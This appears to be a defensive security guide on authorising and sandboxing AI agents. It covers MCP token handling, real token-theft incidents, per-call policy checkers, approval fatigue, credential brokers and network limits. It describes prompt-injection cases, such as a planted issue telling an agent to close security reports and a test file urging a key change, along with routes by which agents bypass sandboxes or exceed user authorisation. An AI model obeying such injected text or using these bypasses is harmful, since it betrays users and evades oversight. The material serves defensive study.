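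When an agent reaches a service through an MCP server, the service may not know which user made the request. Suppose a developer asks an agent to close a GitHub issue, and the agent calls a remote MCP server, which calls GitHub. If the server uses one account for everybody, GitHub records only that account and can't apply the developer's own permissions. A developer who isn't allowed to close issues can then close them through the server, unless the server checks the developer's permissions itself.

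An MCP server can also give an attacker access that the user approved for a different program. *Security Best Practices* describes a server that connects many MCP clients to an outside service but has only one registered identity there. When a user approves the connection, the outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it can skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register their own client with the MCP server and send the user a link that starts a new login. When the user opens the link, the outside service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and issues a login code, which ends up at the attacker's address. The attacker can exchange the code for access in the user's name. To prevent this, the MCP server has to get the user's consent separately for each client before forwarding the user to the outside service.

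### Passing tokens along

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the token it received to another service. Passthrough appears to preserve the user's identity, because a service such as GitHub recognises the developer and applies the developer's permissions. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers to reject tokens issued for anyone else, and to use a separate token for any service they call.

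The ban applies even when the developer has the right to use the service, because a server that forwards tokens without checking them also forwards stolen ones, and an attacker can use it as a relay for taking data out. The server can't reliably distinguish one client from another in its logs, because it may be unable to read the token. Requests may also appear to the service to come from a source other than the server that sent them. A client with a token that the service accepts can also bypass the server and any request limits it was supposed to enforce.

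The ban works only if a server can identify a token's audience, the service that should accept it. Under RFC 8707, the standard for resource indicators, a client requesting a token adds a `resource` parameter with the address of the server where it will use the token. The authorisation server, which issues tokens, can then restrict the token to that address. The MCP server checks the audience of every token it receives and rejects those meant for other services.

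Restricting each token to one service removes many edges from the access graph. If five services accept the same token, anyone who takes over one of them can use the tokens it receives to access the other four, which makes 20 edges between services. If each service accepts only tokens issued for it, there are none of these edges. But the authorisation server has to issue tokens with that restriction. Model Context Protocol (2025) tells clients to send the `resource` parameter whether or not the authorisation server supports it, so seeing the parameter in a client's requests doesn't prove that the resulting tokens are restricted. An auditor can test whether the MCP server enforces the restriction by sending it a valid token for a different service, preferably from a test account, and checking that it refuses the token.

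The server still needs a token for the next service. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) points out that the protocol forbids passthrough but leaves developers to work out how a server should act for a user elsewhere, and that companies are improvising. A common proposal is token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines. It works like this:

1. The MCP server sends the authorisation server the token it received, which identifies the user. It can add a second token that identifies the program acting for the user.
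2. It also names the service it wants to call.
3. The authorisation server decides whether this program may act for this user at that service.
4. If so, it issues a new token for that service. The token can name the user as its subject and the program in a field called `act`, short for "actor".

If the next service needs to call another, it can exchange the token again, and the new `act` field can contain the earlier `act` field. The final service can then log that an MCP server made the request for an agent acting for a particular developer. The standard treats the earlier actors as information only, so a service shouldn't use them to decide whether to allow a request.

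The same standard makes recording the actor optional. If the new token names only the user, the final service can't distinguish the agent from the person. A vendor's statement that its product uses token exchange therefore doesn't show that its tokens name the agent. The auditor should decode a token from a test account to see whom it names, then check that the final service logs both the user and the agent. Token exchange also needs an authorisation server that supports it and that the final service trusts. A company can arrange this more easily for its own systems than for somebody else's.

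None of this stops a properly delegated request that the user never intended. Suppose a developer asks the agent to sort today's issues, and one of them contains an injected instruction to close every open security report. The agent calls the MCP server with a token for that server. The server exchanges it for an issue tracker token that lists the developer as the user and the agent as the actor, and that permits changes to issues. Every check succeeds, and the tracker closes the reports. The log correctly records that the agent acted for the developer, so a reader could easily conclude that the developer wanted the reports closed.

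Audience checks and token exchange establish who is making a request and where the token is valid, but not whether the particular request makes sense. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, on the blog of the authorisation company Permit.io, also distinguishes holding a valid token from being allowed to carry out the current operation. The distinction holds even though Permit.io sells products that decide whether an operation is allowed.

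### Stolen tokens

An integration is a standing connection between two products, and it often holds tokens for many customers. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, offered an AI chat agent called Drift that customers could connect to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August 2025 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce customers. The theft affected hundreds of them, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. The attacker did not need to exploit a vulnerability in Salesforce, because the tokens were valid.

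The path started well before August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the company found someone had access to its GitHub account between March and June. The intruder downloaded code from several repositories and set up automated jobs, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) describes the incident as an attack path of the kind an access graph would show. Salesloft kept deployment secrets in GitHub, so control of GitHub led to control of AWS, where the tokens gave access to customers' Salesforce data. The customers had approved an app inside Salesforce, and most had probably never considered that their records now also depended on Salesloft's cloud security.

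The attacker evidently wanted to reach other systems. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker was mainly collecting credentials, because they searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The exported records included support cases, where people sometimes paste a password or key when asking for help. An auditor should therefore mark a support database as a possible source of secrets.

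Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days after publishing their report, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. An access graph would have supported this wider advice from the start, since an attacker who reaches the place where a company keeps tokens for one integration can probably reach the tokens for its other integrations.

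The start-up Context AI had a product in which AI agents made documents and could act in a user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel wasn't a Context AI customer, but its Google Workspace settings appear to have let the employee grant this access. In March 2026 an intruder got into Context AI's AWS environment and probably stole some users' tokens.

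According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker could list and decrypt customers' environment variables, except those that customers had marked as sensitive. Many of these variables may have held keys and passwords for other systems. Neither company's statement explains how the attacker got from a stolen token to control of the whole Workspace account, which would be the most useful step for other companies to know about.

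According to the companies and investigators, neither incident involved prompt injection. The attackers already had tokens, so they could contact the services directly without tricking a model. AI mattered because the products collected broad permissions from many people so that agents could act for them. An ordinary calendar app with the same tokens would have exposed its users in the same way.

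Stolen tokens and prompt injection call for different defences. An attacker who injects text has to work through the wrapper, so a missing tool or a blocked command can stop the attack, whereas a thief who has copied the token bypasses the wrapper and its checks. Audience binding wouldn't have helped in the Drift case either, because the attacker used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, where they were valid. The auditor should therefore run the search from the agent's tools, subject to the wrapper's controls, and also from each token by itself, subject only to the conditions that the receiving service enforces.

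A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a token, but someone also has to be able to revoke it. Context AI had already closed the affected AWS environment when it learned that the tokens had probably been stolen, but shutting down a server doesn't cancel copies of the tokens it held. Vercel similarly warns customers that deleting a project leaves its exposed keys working, so they have to replace the keys first. An auditor can record which service can revoke each secret on the graph and who in the company is allowed to do it.

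## Checking each tool call before it runs

Even the narrowest suitable GitHub token lets the issue-sorting agent edit or close any issue in the repository. Before running the comment tool, the wrapper can apply a stricter limit by comparing the issue number in the call with the number of the issue that started the job, and refusing the call if they differ. This is per-call authorisation, a check outside the model on whether a call with these argument values is allowed now.

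With many wrappers, the developer chooses which tools the agent can call, and the wrapper then runs any well-formed call to them. A type check may confirm that an account number is a string, but it would also accept an attacker's account number.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to check a call's arguments as well as its tool. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted injections. In one task, the user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the standing order for the rent. The injection in the notice asks the agent to redirect a different standing order to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of permitted tools can't separate them. Across the benchmark, such a list allowed every call needed for 99 of the 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the argument values did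 so for one. The researchers wrote that second list from the benchmark's own solutions, which no developer has in advance, so it is a target to work towards.

### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for per-call checks. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools the model can call, but none checks by default whether the argument values are authorised. The audit lists the exact version of each toolkit, so anyone can repeat it.

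LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. LangChain has callbacks, functions that run when a tool is called, but they are meant for observing calls and don't reliably block them. Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose the permitted actions and supply a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

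To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran the call against a simulated payment system. Because the output was fixed, the test doesn't measure how often a model would produce such a call. A separate sweep of 27 models addresses that question.

The audit is one person's work and covers only public client code, so Stripe's own servers may check more. It doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the three, and developers can add their own checks. Leaving the checks to developers is defensible, because a framework can't know which accounts a company pays. But a developer who assumes the framework does the checking will end up with no check.

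### One payout through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a checker called ScopeGate. Suppose a payment agent proposes a payout of $400 to `acct_ATTACKER_999`, and the company's policy permits payouts of up to $500 to one verified account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. ScopeGate works through these steps:

1. It looks for the tool in the policy. The payout tool is there, so the check continues. A misspelt or newly discovered tool would fail.
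2. It compares the constrained arguments with their permitted values. The attacker's account isn't on the list, so ScopeGate denies the call and stops.
3. If the account had been the verified one, ScopeGate would check that the amount was a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. It would then require an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The key has to come from the wrapper, not the model.
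5. It allows a call only after every check has passed. An error anywhere counts as a denial.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared evasions, such as invisible characters in an account name, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a second test, another model had 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked all of them. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. These results are weak evidence about more complicated policies, because Mellafe Zuvic designed both the defence and the tests, and checking an account against a list with one entry is hard to get wrong.

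An early version had a bug that let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for undefined results. Any greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a rule that denies amounts greater than the ceiling never denies NaN. The current version allows an amount only if it is finite and within range. The two rules give the same answer for ordinary positive amounts, so tests with typical payouts wouldn't catch the bug.

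The published procedure still has two gaps that a company would need to fill. It checks only the arguments the policy mentions, so an argument the policy's author forgot can have any value. The ceiling also applies to each call separately, so an agent could make ten payouts of $499 if each had a valid key.

### Who writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly. If injected text can change both the account in the call and the list of verified accounts, the check compares the attacker's value with itself. Indirect routes are easy to miss. For example, the checker might read its verified accounts from a supplier database that the agent is allowed to update.

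This rule is safe but laborious, because people have to write every policy. Progent, a research system, has a model write the rules for each task and revise them as tool results arrive, which exposes the policy to untrusted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. On a small open model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote injections that presented the malicious call as a necessary, already authorised step, to persuade the policy-writing model to permit it. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, so the disguise didn't help. The disguise may also have made the agent less likely to obey the injections, and the researchers tried only this one kind.

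Forbidding revisions can also weaken protection. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's initial rules, the rules left open about 56% more unneeded access, weighted by potential harm. A sensible compromise is to automatically apply revisions that narrow access and have a person approve any that widen it.

### Separate permissions for each subagent

CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, also uses a model to predict permissions, but does so before the agent reads any project files. The model sees only the user's request and the file names. Ordinary code validates the prediction and freezes it as the upper limit on the agent's permissions for the task. An outsider may have chosen some of the file names, and the researchers did not test this risk.

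CapScope has separate permissions for reading, writing and running commands. A read or write permission covers a file or folder, and the wrapper resolves links and `..` in a path before comparing it with the permission. A command permission covers commands that begin with certain words. The wrapper splits a compound command and checks each part, so permission to run the testing program `pytest` doesn't cover a second command attached to it.

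CapScope gives each subagent only part of the task's permissions. In the paper's main example, a developer asks an agent to repair some login code. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the source. A malicious test file prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with a new key to put in the source code. A single policy for the whole task would allow this edit, because the repair requires writing to the source folder. CapScope blocks it because the subagent that read the notice has no permission to write.

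Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They put injections in five places, including the README, `AGENTS.md` and the output of tests, and compared four arrangements in 300 runs with the model qwen3.5-flash:

| Authorisation | Injected action ran | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
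| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped, because the injections asked for ordinary things such as running one of the project's own utilities. With CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from refusing tool calls. All three attacks that got through came from `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues attribute them to permissions wider than the subtask needed, or permissions that the injected text had influenced when the main agent delegated the work.

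CapScope took more than twice as long as running the agent without authorisation checks, partly because the model often repeated calls that the wrapper had refused. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction of which permissions the job needed left out permission to edit the source. Larger jobs would make that prediction harder. The issue-sorting agent does one fixed task without subagents, so a short handwritten policy would suit it better than CapScope.

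### What a rule can't decide

A program can list permitted recipients but not acceptable email bodies. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) therefore treats arguments differently according to their role, so a web page may supply the text of an email but not its recipient. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested a checker of this kind, IntentFlow, against 200 attacks. It stopped all 134 that changed a recipient, file path or other argument that determines whom or what a call reaches. Of the 32 that changed content, such as email subjects and file contents, 24 succeeded. The issue-sorting agent can avoid this problem if the model picks a classification from a list and the wrapper writes the comment.

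Even a value from a trusted source can be wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager" and it picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check that looked only at where values came from allowed all 50 such calls. IntentFlow also compares the value with the user's request, and it blocked all 50. But the benchmark supplied correct interpretations of the requests, and a hand-compiled directory linked phrases like "my manager" to addresses. In a separate test with network services, IntentFlow blocked 16 of 30 legitimate requests, mostly because it couldn't determine which service the user meant.

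Commands are even harder to check, because a permitted command can run any code in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a supplied tool. The tool also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. In another case, a requested database update deleted three tables. Both commands were what the user had asked for, and Claude Code's automatic reviewer allowed them. The paper's system first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. For the database update, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough reason to stop. But a trial run can't reveal everything, because a script like the one in Mozilla's demonstration may fetch different commands the next time it runs.

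Checks also cost completed tasks. Sharma and colleagues measured this for five systems that use a model to write the policy or judge each call. The table gives their results with Claude Sonnet 5 in that role:

| System | Attacks left open | Change in tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| Progent | 34 of 609 | 0 |
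| AC4A | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |

An attack left open would succeed only if the agent's model also proposed the necessary calls. AC4A left more attacks open than Progent and also lost far more tasks, so refusing more calls doesn't necessarily stop more attacks. The number of tasks lost also depends on the model that writes the rules. Progent lost none here, but when Narisetty and colleagues ran it with their small model, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

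### Asking a person

Human approval is another per-call check. A person can judge an email's wording or an unusual request that no rule anticipated, but only if they read the permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

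The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing prompts with an automatic reviewer. People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. They saw few prompts, and each described the action in plain language. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the better result, but both the wording and the number of prompts probably matter.

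Most commercial agents show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for approval to run `setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. Users had switched to automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed.

Reviewing code carefully or knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't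 (70% against 43%). They were still more likely to do so after the researchers accounted for how much each developer used agents.

Code review may also get laxer. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found that reviewers' approval rate for code changes proposed by agents rose from 30.1% to 36.8% with experience, while they put less effort into comments. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. The researchers think habit and workload explain the pattern better than justified trust, though trust may account for some of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A wrapper therefore shouldn't turn repeated approval into a permanent permission.

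Standing rules could reduce the number of approval prompts, but people don't always write useful ones. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Developers, by contrast, often write rules that allow too much. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have created a rule that lets it run shell commands without asking. Many of these rules permit an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code.

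A second model can review calls without the fatigue that a human reviewer would develop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools, so that these can't influence its decision. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user authorised. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but treated a related request as consent, for example by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such a reviewer is a useful extra filter, but a fixed rule should come first for calls that involve money or production systems. The wrapper can then prompt a person only for the few calls that need judgement, and show the recipient, the amount or the expected changes instead of a raw command.

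### What to look for in the code

An auditor should first confirm that every tool call goes through the check. This means finding each place where the wrapper starts a process, calls a tool's function or sends a request with a credential, including in the code that runs subagents. The check must be able to block the call, not only record it. The issue-sorting agent, for example, can bypass the comment tool's comparison of issue numbers if its shell can run GitHub's command-line program with the same token.

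The call that runs must also be the one that passed the check. IntentFlow hashes the tool's name and arguments when it approves a call, recomputes the hash just before execution, and refuses to run the call if the two hashes differ. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties a user's confirmation to the complete call in the same way, so changing any argument cancels the approval.

The auditor should read the error handling closely to find out what happens if the policy file is missing, the tool is unknown, the policy service doesn't respond, or nobody is there to answer a prompt. In each case the wrapper should deny the call. Allowing it, as developers sometimes do to keep the agent useful, may gain nothing. In tests by Ameur and colleagues, a version of IntentFlow that allowed calls it couldn't resolve completed no more legitimate requests than the strict version and let through 5 of 30 attacks.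 Good test cases include NaN as an amount, empty values and arguments of the wrong type.

Finally, the agent must not be able to change the policy. The project folder is a poor place for the policy file because both contributors and the agent can edit it there. As a partial safeguard, Claude Code starts a session in manual mode if a project's settings file specifies `bypassPermissions`, the mode without permission prompts, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The agent may also be able to edit a policy in the user's home folder, because shell commands usually run under the user's account. The auditor can test this by trying to edit the policy from the account that runs the agent's tools.

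## Keeping secrets and network access away from the agent

A wrapper can check a command before it runs but can't monitor what the new process does afterwards. For this reason, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating system controls, which cover every process in a sandbox however it started. In the issue-sorting agent, for example, a script in the shell could use `GITHUB_TOKEN` to bypass the comment tool's check of the issue number.

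The team can keep the token out of the agent's reach and limit which machines its processes can contact. Neither control depends on a person or model recognising a bad command, whereas most of the defences Jha and colleagues surveyed rely on a model's judgement.

### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate process that keeps a secret and makes authenticated requests on the agent's behalf. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* describes a tool for running Codex in automated jobs, which starts a small broker when the job supplies an OpenAI key. The broker's own documentation, *codex-responses-api-proxy*, explains the steps:

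1. A privileged user starts the broker and feeds it the key as input, so that the key isn't in the broker's environment.
2. Codex runs without those privileges. It sends its request for the model to the broker, at an address on the same machine, without a key.
3. The broker checks the request. It accepts only the POST method, which submits data, and only the path `/v1/responses`. It refuses everything else.
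4. It drops any login header that the sender supplied, adds one containing the real key, and forwards the request to OpenAI.
5. It returns the answer to Codex.

This works only if the agent can't read the broker's memory. On GitHub's own machines, the default account can use `sudo` to gain administrator rights without a password, and an administrator can read any process's memory. By default, the action therefore removes the account's `sudo` rights for the rest of the job before it starts Codex. It can also run Codex under a separate account.

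The action's `read-only` option protects the key less, although it sounds stricter. It stops Codex from changing files or using the network directly, but it leaves `sudo` in place and still allows reads from `/proc`, the folder that exposed Claude Code's key. OpenAI's *Security*, a guide to the action, warns that this combination can expose the key and often surprises developers.

Codex may also leave a process running or alter code that a later step in the job will execute. OpenAI recommends making Codex the last step and passing its answer to a new job. In one example in OpenAI's documentation, a second job posts Codex's review, but the permission to write to pull requests is in the first job, where Codex runs and doesn't need it. The example in OpenAI's README is better because it gives write permissions only to the second job. An auditor should check which version a team copied.

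### Possession and use

A broker stops an attacker from copying a key and using it later from another machine, but it doesn't stop harmful requests sent through the broker while the agent is running. OpenAI warns teams that let anyone trigger the action to watch for strangers using up their quota, for example by opening issues about Bitcoin mining in an unrelated project. The strangers never obtain the key, but the broker accepts their requests because they are ordinary requests to the model.

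The same weakness is more serious with a GitHub token. If a broker added `GITHUB_TOKEN` to every request for GitHub, a script in the issue-sorting agent's shell could still close every issue in the repository. The broker needs limits on the destination, method and resource:

| Limit | Rule for the issue-sorting agent | Example of a refused request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Add the token only to requests for `api.github.com` | A request to any other host |
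| Method | Permit GET for reading and POST for commenting | A PATCH request, which can close an issue |
| Resource | Permit reads in this repository and comments on the issue that started the job | A comment on a different issue |

The broker must take the issue number from the event that started the job, not from the agent. These rules make the broker stricter than the narrowest suitable token. They also have to cover GitHub's second interface, GraphQL. It uses POST requests to one address for both reads and writes, so the broker should refuse GraphQL requests or examine their contents.

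*Beyond permission prompts* describes how Anthropic uses a proxy to limit an agent's Git access. The Git program in the sandbox logs in to the proxy with a special-purpose credential. The proxy verifies the credential, checks details such as whether the agent is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real GitHub token.

### Placeholders and signatures

Some programs won't start unless they find a key in their environment. A broker can give them a placeholder instead of the real key. In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, for example, `GITHUB_TOKEN` can hold a meaningless string that a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real token. One list, `allowed_domains`, controls where the sandbox can connect, and another, `allowed_hosts`, controls which of those hosts receive the secret. The agent can then download software from a public site without sending the GitHub token there.

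Docker has a similar system. Khan (2026) ran an agent in it for five minutes, during which the agent made dozens of authenticated calls to Anthropic. A search of the agent's environment for keys and tokens found none.

An auditor should check where in a request the broker replaces the placeholder. Docker's *Credentials* describes an experimental option that replaces it anywhere in a request to the approved domain, including the body. Some services expect a key in the body. But if the service publishes what it receives, an injected instruction could make the agent post the placeholder in a comment, and the broker would replace it with the real secret. Replacing the placeholder only in the field where the service expects a key avoids this.

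A placeholder can't replace the real secret in a calculation inside the sandbox, such as signing a request, so the signing has to happen outside. An SSH agent already signs this way with a developer's login keys. Docker's sandboxes forward the SSH agent by default, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, so any process inside can use it to log in or sign data. An auditor should list every server the sandbox can reach that accepts one of these keys.

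A secrets manager stores secrets in encrypted form, but it isn't necessarily a broker. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that if the wrapper fetches a secret from the manager and puts it in the sandbox's environment, the agent's code can read it. In the set-up it describes, one key stays readable in the sandbox, but that key can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service.

### Getting around the broker

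Most internet traffic is encrypted, and an ordinary proxy can't insert a key into an encrypted request. The program can send its request unencrypted to the broker, as Codex does with a broker on the same machine. Alternatively, the broker can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which requires installing the broker's certificate in the agent's environment. Anthropic also warns that some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly.

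*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) is a proposal, not an adopted standard. It recommends network-level blocks on connections that don't go through the broker. Otherwise, an agent that finds another credential on the machine can bypass the broker and its logs.

The broker is also an attractive target because it holds the secrets of many agents or services. Hartman's example is LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to route requests to model providers. In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to its published packages. A broker should therefore be small and have few dependencies. It should also run where the agent can't change its code.

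Hartman prefers to give agents short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, because a proxy delays every request and can stop all of them if it fails. This makes sense for agents that handle only trusted data. For an agent that reads issues filed by strangers, the delay seems worth it, because the proxy can refuse a single harmful request while the token is still valid.

### Which secrets each boundary hides

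Running the agent in a container or virtual machine can keep it from seeing secrets that no broker manages, such as saved logins and SSH keys. A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, while containers share the host's, so a flaw in that shared kernel could let code escape from a container.

| Boundary | What it hides | What the agent may still reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
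| Separate user account | Other accounts' private files, and the memory and environment of their processes | Files that every account can read, and everything else if it can use `sudo` |
| Container | The host's files and processes, unless someone shares them | Variables passed into the container, shared folders, and the host through Docker's socket if someone shares it |
| Virtual machine | The same as a container, with better protection against kernel flaws | Shared folders and forwarded services such as an SSH agent |

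Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Anthropic notes that Firecracker, a lightweight type, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Sharing files with the host is now probably a bigger problem than speed.

Those shared files can undo much of the protection. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a copy of the repository inside the virtual machine and can't change the original. But it can still read the original, including any `.env` file the developer excluded from version control. A developer who chose this mode to protect the project could easily overlook a database password in that file.

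If the agent can write to the original folder, its changes may later run outside the virtual machine, because build scripts, editor tasks and Git hooks run during a developer's ordinary work. Git hooks are especially easy to miss because they don't appear in Git's list of changes. Docker recommends treating files from the sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

### Parts that run outside the sandbox

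Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like Codex's, covers only shell commands and the processes they start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers, and helper programs for the editor and the status line run outside it. A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the Read tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the WebFetch tool. The file and web tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers have the user's full access.

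Claude Code's sandbox is also off by default. If a developer turns it on but a required component is missing, commands run unsandboxed unless `failIfUnavailable` is on. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can request a retry outside the sandbox. A rule that permits the command also approves the retry, so the retry may run without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries.

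Docker runs the agent itself in a virtual machine, so its file tools run there too. But Docker's *Security model* warns that local MCP servers still run on the host. The agent can use such a server to reach files or credentials that the virtual machine was supposed to hide.

The editor needs the same check, because it may start its own tools with the developer's privileges. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, including its hooks, skills and MCP start-up scripts. An auditor can list every process that starts during a session and note whether it runs inside the sandbox.

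### Limiting outbound connections

By default, Codex's commands have no network access. A developer can turn it on and restrict it with `network_proxy`, which sends traffic through a proxy that applies domain rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that `network_proxy` does nothing while network access is off. `network_proxy` is also off by default, so a developer who turns on network access just to install a package lets commands connect anywhere.

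With both settings on, an empty list of domains permits no outside connections. The developer adds rules in these forms:

| Rule | What it matches |
| --- | --- |
| `example.com` | Only that exact host |
| `*.example.com` | Subdomains such as `api.example.com`, but not `example.com` |
| `**.example.com` | Both `example.com` and its subdomains |
| `*` | Every public host, except those that another rule denies |

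A rule that denies a host overrides any rule that allows it. Codex also blocks local and private addresses by default, even if an allowed hostname points to one. This should keep commands from reaching a cloud server's metadata service. An attacker may still be able to use DNS rebinding, which changes the address behind a hostname between Codex's check and the connection. OpenAI says its check reduces but does not remove this risk, and recommends a second control at a lower level of the network if hostile hostnames are a concern.

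The main weakness of a domain list is that an allowed service may accept uploads. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a broad domain that could let data out. If the issue-sorting agent can connect to GitHub directly, an attacker could put their own GitHub token in an issue and use an injected instruction to make the agent upload private files to the attacker's account. The domain list would allow the upload, and the attack wouldn't need the team's token. A broker that replaces the sender's login header, as Codex's does, blocks this attack if the agent can reach GitHub only through the broker.

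Wildcards make the problem worse. Docker's default allowlist includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many Google services besides AI models. An auditor should find out what data an outsider could receive through each permitted domain, and whether the domain can contact other sites on the agent's behalf.

Encryption also limits what a filter can check. By default, Anthropic's filter relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't look inside the encrypted traffic. With a technique called domain fronting, a program can sometimes name an allowed host to the filter and a different one inside the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names.

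Even a perfect filter has to let the issue-sorting agent post public comments, so those comments must still be limited to a fixed set of classifications.

### NVIDIA's priorities

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory:

- Block connections to unapproved hosts, because an attacker can use them to steal data or control the machine remotely.
- Block writes outside the project folder. Files such as a shell profile run automatically, so changing one can give an attacker a way out of the sandbox.
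- Block the agent from changing its configuration files, including those inside the project. These can add hooks or MCP servers, which often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants only direct edits by the user here, with no option to approve the agent's changes.

They also recommend six further controls:

- Prevent reads outside the project folder, so that an attacker finds fewer secrets and learns less about the machine.
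- Put the editor and everything it starts in the sandbox, which limits the harm from hooks and local MCP servers.
- Use a virtual machine or similar technology to protect the host's kernel.
- Ask for approval each time an action would break the isolation rules, because approving it once shouldn't permit repeats.
- Supply secrets without sharing them with the agent, for instance through a broker.
- Delete or reset sandboxes regularly so that secrets and private code don't accumulate in them.

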